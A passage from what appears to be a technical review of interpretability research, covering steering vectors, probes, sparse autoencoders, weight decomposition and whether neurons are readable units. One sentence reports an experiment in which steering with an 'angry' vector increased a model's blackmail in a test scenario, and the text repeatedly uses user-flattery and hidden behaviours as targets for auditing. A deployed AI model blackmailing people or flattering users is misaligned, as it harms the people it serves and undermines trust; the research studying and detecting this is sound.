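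Reading an emotion from activations is weaker evidence than steering with it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the reading test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Averaging these vectors over a story, without a language model, identified the correct emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The stories never named the emotion, but a story about grief uses other words associated with grief. Sofroniew and colleagues have a better test of reading, which changes only the number in a user's stated dose of a painkiller. The readout for "terrified" rose as the dose increased to a dangerous level.

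### Whether one vector reads and steers

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Across 35 emotions, the better an emotion's readout predicted which activities the model preferred, the more steering with that emotion's vector changed those preferences (a correlation of 0.85). The same vector can evidently be used for both reading and steering, though it is not necessarily the best one for either.

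Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ describes how activations vary within each group of examples and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the ordinary mean difference. A small λ gives more weight to directions in which each group varies little, and so separates the groups more cleanly. A harder push usually has more effect, so they adjusted each push to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

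One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when the test was repeated at ten layers. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when reading and steering used the same kind of text. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, and an accurate probe's direction is a poor guide to the best steering direction.

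The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probes worked best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20 in one model that handles text, images and sound. A researcher who steers wherever a probe is most accurate may therefore choose both the wrong layer and the wrong direction.

### Steering that reverses

Steering that works on average can still fail in many cases. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that success depended mostly on the data set and less on the model, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a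 model's character and attitudes. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat helped on average, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across data sets.

Steering worked best where the difference between the activations for the two answers pointed in a similar direction across training examples. Suppose that along some direction this difference is 3 for two examples and −2 for a third. The average is about 1.3, so adding it pushes the third example the wrong way. Steering also worked better where the mean difference cleanly separated the activations for the two answers. Researchers can check both measures before steering, because they need only the training activations.

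A steering vector's effect can also depend on how consistently the model answers a question. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model was confidently wrong, giving the same wrong answer each time.

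Steering too strongly can reverse the effect. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model with vectors for mathematical concepts. At moderate strength, 48 of 53 vectors moved their concept in the intended direction. In a separate test on pairs of related concepts, strongly subtracting the broader concept's vector raised that concept's readout in the resulting text by at least 28 standard deviations. Similarly, adding a little of Sofroniew and colleagues' "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

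### Directions that depend on the examples

Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors performed about equally well, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A vector that steers a behaviour may therefore not be the only direction that does so.

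*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains one reason why different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Adding a vector v at a small strength α changes the output by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then v + u has the same effect as v, and a researcher who looks only at outputs cannot tell them apart. The direction of the disconnected neuron in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network is one such u.

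Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. Adding random perpendicular vectors to v made little difference in two models, but adding a random vector usually has little effect anyway. They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from another method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet the outputs hardly differed. If small pushes act linearly, then probably neither vector changed sentiment much. Braun and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because they compared outputs with and without steering for each vector and found that steering helped on average.

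The choice of examples also affects how distinct a direction appears. Barenholtz discusses a 2026 study by Tagliabue and colleagues that found a direction for pain in 25 models. The researchers first built this direction by subtracting a set of examples that included fear and negative emotion. Its cosines with fear and negative emotion were only 0.12 and 0.21, which suggested that the models represented pain separately. When the researchers subtracted neutral examples instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

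### Curved structures and small subspaces

Some concepts need more than one direction, however well a researcher chooses the examples. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a ring, in the order of the week. If the ring were a circle of radius 1, Tuesday and Sunday would both have a readout of 0.62 along the direction from its centre to Monday, so that direction could distinguish them only in combination with a second one.

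Steering in a straight line also works poorly when activations form a ring. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day's activations lie. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along such lines, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. When they moved activations along the curve, probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. They found similar results for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related distortion for numerical estimates, where steering in a straight line moved the average to the intended value but made the predictions too spread out.

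The ring refutes the claim that every concept has one direction. It is compatible with the weaker claim that each concept has a small subspace, although Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves within 64 dimensions, more than a simple circle needs. Separate directions for reading and steering also require only two dimensions, and Braun and colleagues' seven vectors span at most seven of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2. When steering reverses its effect on some inputs, adding the same vector every time fails, but the results could still be compatible with a small subspace if the vector that works lies within it and varies from one input to the next.

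The weaker claim would fail if the number of dimensions kept growing as researchers tried new kinds of input, for example if an eighth prompt format needed an eighth dimension. To support the claim, researchers would also have to show that removing the subspace ends the behaviour, which steering experiments do not test. Allowing more dimensions makes the claim easier to satisfy by accident, because a search can then more easily find dormant pathways like those that produced misleading results in subspace patching.

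A different challenge to the weaker claim is that the relevant subspace may change from one part of activation space to another. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of two models into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions. They used no labels, so nobody had to name a concept first. One region might contain text about film genres, with directions that distinguish fantasy from detective stories. Broader concepts often covered several neighbouring regions, such as separate emotion regions for happiness and surprise.

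Shafran and colleagues then checked which parts of this description mattered to the models. The centres alone worked as well as the centres and directions together for identifying a city's continent. But leaving out the directions cut accuracy in one model from 80% to 39% for identifying the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A single subspace for all inputs might miss such local variation, or have to be much larger to include it. The tests covered facts and answer positions, and their results don't show how many regions a trait such as flattery would involve.

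### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Shafran and colleagues also steered models by moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre μ:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

In most settings, steering with the regions' centres worked better than steering with mean differences or with sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a large dictionary of directions. The median score roughly doubled in Gemma 2 2B and rose by about a third in Llama 3.1 8B, although one layer of Llama was an exception. Because steering used only the centres, the improvement is not evidence for the local subspaces. Each method also had its own list of concepts, some of which may have been easier than others. Prompting the model and ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept on labelled examples, both beat the regions. A single direction can therefore steer well if it is trained for that purpose.

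The scoring comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. AxBench found that prompting generally worked best, according to *CLaS-Bench* (2026). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since argued that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines with a procedure that chooses the steering strength separately for each concept.

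Fine-tuning also does well. In a November 2026 test on Gemma 2 2B, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a rank-8 low-rank adapter for each of AxBench's 500 concepts. The adapters averaged 0.914 under a protocol slightly different from the benchmark's own, against 0.867 for a rival method, the shift adapter. The paper notes that 20% of the concepts concern programming and the web, and that none is a language or an output format. Most of the benchmark therefore measures how well a method can make a model bring up a subject, and a method could do well on it but still fail to make a model flatter its users less.

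## Neurons, learned features and weight components as units

To build a steering vector, a researcher has to name a concept and collect examples of it, whereas reverse engineering starts by dividing the network into parts. The choice of parts affects every claim about location, since "a few parts" means little without a definition of a part. Sharkey and colleagues argued that neurons, heads and layers were the wrong choice, and most researchers agreed. In late 2026, however, several groups argued that neurons had been a good choice all along.

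### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers call the neurons in an MLP a privileged basis because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Swapping two neurons leaves the network's computation unchanged, but mixing them changes it. Suppose the function sets negative numbers to zero, and two neurons receive 1 and −1. The result is (1, 0). If an engineer rotated the pair by 45 degrees first, the function would receive (1.41, 0) and leave it unchanged, and rotating back would give (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which quantities are on separate neurons. The residual stream has no such function, but *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar patterns along individual entries of the stream in independently trained models.

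Early researchers found neurons in image networks that matched recognisable things, and others, which they called polysemantic, that seemed to match several unrelated things. The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, Anthropic scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

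The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which builds on the view that activations are a sum of concept directions. Under this hypothesis, there are many more directions than neurons, but only a few are in use at any moment.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent, with directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the readouts along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later layer that ignores negative values gets the right answer. When the first two are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each concept appears at half strength. This works well only if concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the first neuron polysemantic, because all three concepts change its activation.

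### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, the natural units are the directions, and someone has to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = f(Ax + b)

x̂ = Dz

where f is a non-linear function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of x, and the second rewards using few entries of z. Each column of D is a direction, usually called a feature, and the matching entry of z is its strength. For the two-neuron layer, a successful autoencoder would have three entries in z and learn f₁, f₂ and f₃ as the columns of D. Autoencoders used in practice are much larger, and a typical one for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

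The method appeals to researchers looking for an unknown behaviour because they don't have to name a concept beforehand. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2024, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Researchers inspected 50 features and 50 neurons, all chosen at random. The features were significantly easier to interpret than the neurons, which typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

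### Doubts about learned features

If a model has one true set of features, different autoencoders should find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up activations but should not be taken as a list of what the model really uses.

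A second doubt is about the scores researchers use to judge features. Usually, a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and researchers then check whether the description helps a model recognise where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on the open Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave each word in the trained model's input a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

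A random network turns the same word into similar activations whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can recover a feature for the word "crown", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. Heap and colleagues tested for this by counting how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. Training therefore changes the features, but the standard score does not detect the change.

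In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Each vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 of the directions, some of which were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. One recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones, so they would miss a behaviour that appears rarely.

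Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while holding one component at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits, against 0.72. One restricted version could still learn a good deal, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The results show that the scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own units, but they don't settle whether ordinary autoencoders find some of them.

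Good features would not be enough to explain how the model works either. A May 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discussed features that are active on the word "green" and favour similar outputs. Such features can look alike but affect the model differently. The connections between features can also be misleading, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features in different layers interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the calculated weight between two features can be large even if they are never active on the same input.

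### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids describing activations and divides the weights themselves. The interpretability company Goodfire published the first application to a full language model in May 2026. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece of the weight matrix works like a rank-one adapter, reading along the direction v and writing along the direction u. Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its pieces. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

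Infinitely many sums equal W, so training has to pick out a useful one:

1. For each token, a helper network estimates how important every piece is, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable).
2. The procedure multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1. It can therefore remove a piece with importance 0, weaken it or leave it alone, but it cannot touch a piece with importance 1.
3. It chooses these numbers at random in some runs. In others, it searches for the combination that does most damage.
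4. Training penalises any change in the model's output, the total importance of the pieces, pieces that are important on many inputs, and a large Δ.

Unlike its predecessors, the method searches for damaging combinations of pieces to remove. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant pieces together would not detect their importance. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

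Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into simpler pieces. The procedure used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and an average token required 205 of them. Making more pieces available did not increase the number used, whereas rival methods kept splitting broad features into narrower ones. The reconstruction was imperfect, since keeping only the important pieces raised the model's average loss in predicting the next word from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

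Many of the pieces in the attention layers spread across several heads. In the second layer, one pair of pieces directs attention to recent words, and removing one of the two reduced this attention in several heads. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would have found the function scattered, even though a single pair of pieces performs it. Whether a function looks local can therefore depend on the choice of unit.

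The most instructive example concerns a single word. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction twice, once with the search for damaging combinations and once without, and then weakened everything else in different ways:

| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
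|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Weakened in the most damaging way found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two short paths, one carrying femaleness from "princess" and one predicting a pronoun after "lost". They are sufficient to produce the word, but they don't suppress the paths that favour other words, so partly restoring the wrong pieces destroys the prediction. The 150 pieces give a better but still incomplete account.

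Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey suspect that the same fault affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which rarely tests damaging combinations. Their own decomposition withstands only limited testing. The worst combination found in 20 steps of search changed the output moderately, but the worst found in 160 steps wrecked the model. They do not think a perfect score would be desirable, because a long search may find combinations that reveal little about how the model normally works. A few pieces also look polysemantic. For instance, the one that responds to female names also responds in what seem to be scientific contexts. A four-layer model also has few of the behaviours that worry auditors, so nobody yet knows whether flattery in a large model could be decomposed into pieces of this kind.

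### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers have questioned the evidence against neurons as units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders had often measured an MLP's output after its second matrix, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

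One study's main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The parents" should continue with "are" or "is". The researchers scored neurons with a gradient method, kept the highest scorers and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and these circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features.

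They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing each group altered the model's answer as expected, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

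These are real interventions on a widely used model, and they make it hard to argue that neurons are hopeless units. The number 200 is less certain, because setting all other neurons to their averages resembles the milder tests in the princess example, in which six pieces seemed sufficient. A search for damaging combinations might raise the count considerably. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

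### The case that neurons are already readable

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026. Recent models calculate a neuron's activation as a product, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

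The essay is partly a retraction. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to be spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. In the original model, InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Smaller versions of the improved network had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds. They did not pack unrelated things together, whereas the superposition hypothesis predicts that they would.

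Much depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that many neurons start by responding to one pattern and later respond to related ones. One responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Watching a neuron during training can reveal these connections, but a generous enough observer could connect almost anything. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on where one draws the line, particularly for weak activations, and offers it as a rough guide.

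Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. When they kept the 320 most active neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

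They also traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. Research agents (AI systems that run experiments) then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was easy because the alternative was random text, which is seldom related to the neuron's subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

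Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers an old worry that each layer might encode concepts differently.

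A neuron also counts as having one function more easily under their definition than under one based on inputs. The neuron that helps to name both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel is polysemantic by its inputs, because it responds to two unrelated subjects, but its one function by output is to add "John". The Anthropic figure of 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, and neither directly confirms the other.

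Readable neurons could be useful even if the counts are debatable. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help an auditor look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

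The older negative results may partly reflect older models. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identified the functions of only 27 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 and classed about 3,040 as entangled. Recent models compute neuron activations as a product, which GPT-2 does not, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this change may have helped make neurons more selective. Better tools could also explain the newer results, but nobody seems to have tested the two explanations separately by applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2.

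### Replies in November

All of the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' study came from one model. A group writing under the name inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron in each layer, the share of neurons fell with size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

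| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The test is somewhat stricter for larger models, because they start with a lower loss and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. A twentyfold increase seems too large for this alone to explain.

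The original figure of 7.8% was also low partly because Tigges and colleagues left out their model's one shared expert, which is active on every token. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If neurons are instead selected from a single pool of all active neurons, the model needs 12%.

The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity, because it sorts the tokens and each expert's neurons receive only the ones sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result could be different.

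The replies undermine the inference that if a model uses only a small share of its neurons, an investigator has few things to examine. They don't show that neurons are hard to interpret, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with one clear function.

The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) raised another objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want to interpret models largely to anticipate bad behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, so descriptions that fit ordinary text prove little. The post recommends trying the methods on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, among other types of text. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

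No experiment is reported for the objection, but the arithmetic of the loss supports it. Suppose one token in 10,000 begins a flattering remark, and removing some neurons raises the loss on those tokens by 5, enough to nearly eliminate the remarks. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, more than a hundred times as much. Removing 92.2% of the neurons could therefore eliminate many rare behaviours and still pass the test.

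According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring reasoning that models do not write down.

### Readable parts and compact behaviours

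Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one job, a particular behaviour could still depend on many neurons. Suppose the four neurons of the toy layer respond to a user's own writing, requests for an opinion, signs of nervousness and exclamation marks. An investigator could label all four correctly, but the flattery would still depend equally on all of them, and deleting any one would weaken it by only a quarter. Conversely, a behaviour might depend on a single neuron that also responds to three unrelated things, which would make it compact but hard to recognise.

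The measurements so far concern single predictions. The model needs about 150 pieces of its weights to write "her" after "The princess lost", and one question about Dallas involves 257 neurons. A behaviour such as flattery covers many different inputs, each with its own set of neurons or weight pieces. If 100 kinds of flattering answer each used 100 shared neurons and 100 of their own, the behaviour would involve 10,100 neurons.

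Neurons common to all examples of a behaviour are not necessarily where it resides. When Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey changed "princess" to "prince", 95 of the 150 pieces stayed the same. These included the path that predicts a pronoun after "lost", which is used in both sentences, but not the pieces that carried femaleness. Parts that recur across every example of flattery could likewise be the ones that produce grammatical English. To find out, an investigator would have to compare them with the parts used in honest answers.

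## Theories of why networks develop specialised parts

A trained network may use separate parts for flattery and deserved praise, or the same neurons for both. Several groups of theorists have tried to predict which will happen by studying training, mostly in networks simple enough to describe with equations. Some theories predict that single neurons specialise, while others predict that directions, skills or attention heads do, so evidence for one theory is not necessarily evidence for the others.

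### Students that learn from a teacher network

The teacher-student set-up lets researchers study specialisation in a network whose ideal parts are known beforehand, unlike those of a language model. One small network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. A second network of similar design, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Because researchers know the teacher's weights, they can check whether each hidden neuron in the student has come to match one in the teacher. They measure this by the overlap between the two neurons' incoming weights. A student neuron that copies one teacher neuron exactly has an overlap of 1 with that neuron and, if the teacher's neurons are unrelated, 0 with the others.

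In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived equations for how these overlaps change during training. With three hidden neurons in each network, learning had three stages:

1. The student's neurons quickly became alike. Each had an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher neuron.
2. The error stayed at about 0.02 while the student worked through many more examples.
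3. Each student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron grew towards 1, its other overlaps shrank towards 0, and the error fell towards zero.

The plateau in the second stage comes from a symmetry. In this design, two hidden neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they separate only because their starting weights differ slightly. A student neuron that starts with a slightly larger overlap with one teacher neuron receives updates that enlarge this overlap and reduce its others. The difference grows exponentially but can start out tiny. Saad and Solla used initial overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², and a difference of that size has to grow by a factor of 100 billion to reach 0.1. Early in this growth, the error hardly changes, so someone who watched only the error would not notice that the neurons had begun to specialise.

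This account predicts that specialised neurons will form, but which student neuron takes which role depends on chance. A retrained student may therefore have the same neurons in a different order.

The result also depends on whether the student has as many neurons as the teacher. When it has fewer, each student neuron matches one teacher neuron and also overlaps slightly with the unmatched ones. For ten student neurons and eleven teacher neurons, Saad and Solla's approximate formulas give each student neuron an overlap of 0.99 with its matched teacher neuron, 0.10 with the unmatched one and less than 0.001 with the rest. A shortage of neurons can therefore produce neurons with one main function and a weak second one, which is a milder kind of sharing than superposition.

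When a student network has more neurons than it needs, several may do the same job. In one example from *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student with four neurons learned from a teacher with two, and two student neurons copied each teacher neuron. Deleting one of the copies would remove only part of the pair's contribution.

Specialisation also requires enough data. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), below a critical number of examples even the best possible learner gives all its hidden neurons the same weights. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* found that, as the training set grows, specialisation develops gradually in a student with two hidden neurons but abruptly in one with three or more. The training algorithm also affects specialisation. Inoue, Park and Okada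 showed in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to separate the student's neurons when the teacher's neurons are similar to one another. A variant called natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for its effect on the output, has no plateau at low learning rates.

Training does not always produce specialised neurons. Even with enough neurons and data, a student network can keep substantial overlaps with several teacher neurons at once. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained students with five hidden neurons to imitate teachers with two. Students whose neurons had an S-shaped activation function specialised, but in students with ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero, every neuron overlapped with the teacher's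 neurons.

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that specialisation also depends on the starting weights. With carefully chosen starting weights, a ReLU student specialised and one with an S-shaped activation function did not. This reversed the earlier results, which had seemed to make the activation function decisive. The remaining prediction is that neurons specialise given enough data and suitable starting weights. Nobody can check the overlaps in a language model, because it has no known teacher.

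### Learning one mode at a time

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no non-linear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its learning is more complicated.

The same researchers later used these networks to model how children learn about categories, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as whether each can move or has petals. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. One mode separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and a third trees from flowers. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger if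 the mode accounts for more of the data.

Let a be the strength that the network has learned so far for one mode. In a network with two layers of weights, it obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the overall pace of training. Learning is slow at first because a is small, speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

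With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned after (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and a mode of strength 1 after (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.04. The strong mode is 90% learned before the weak one is 10% learned. The network therefore seems to learn one distinction at a time, although training strengthens both throughout.

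These stages require more than one layer. In a network with a single layer of weights that starts from zero, every mode is half learned at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. With two layers, the update to each layer is multiplied by the weights in the other, so a mode that is almost absent from both is learned slowly at first.

The equation assumes uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights of a special form. Simulations that started from small random weights matched it well. A non-linear network trained on the same task behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

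The theory predicts when a network learns each mode but not which neurons represent it, because its solutions still hold if the hidden layer is rotated. With two modes and two neurons, the modes could lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron, or along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so that both neurons represent both modes. The two networks would learn at the same pace and give the same outputs. Modes are therefore directions, like v and w in the four-neuron layer, and finding specialised neurons would neither support nor refute the theory. Evidence that networks regularly learn weak modes before strong ones would refute it, at least where its assumptions hold.

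By analogy, a trait that accounts for more of a language model's training text should appear earlier. The order in which the evil and humour vectors emerged in OLMo 3 might fit this prediction, but testing it would also require measuring how much of the training text each trait accounts for.

### Races between pathways

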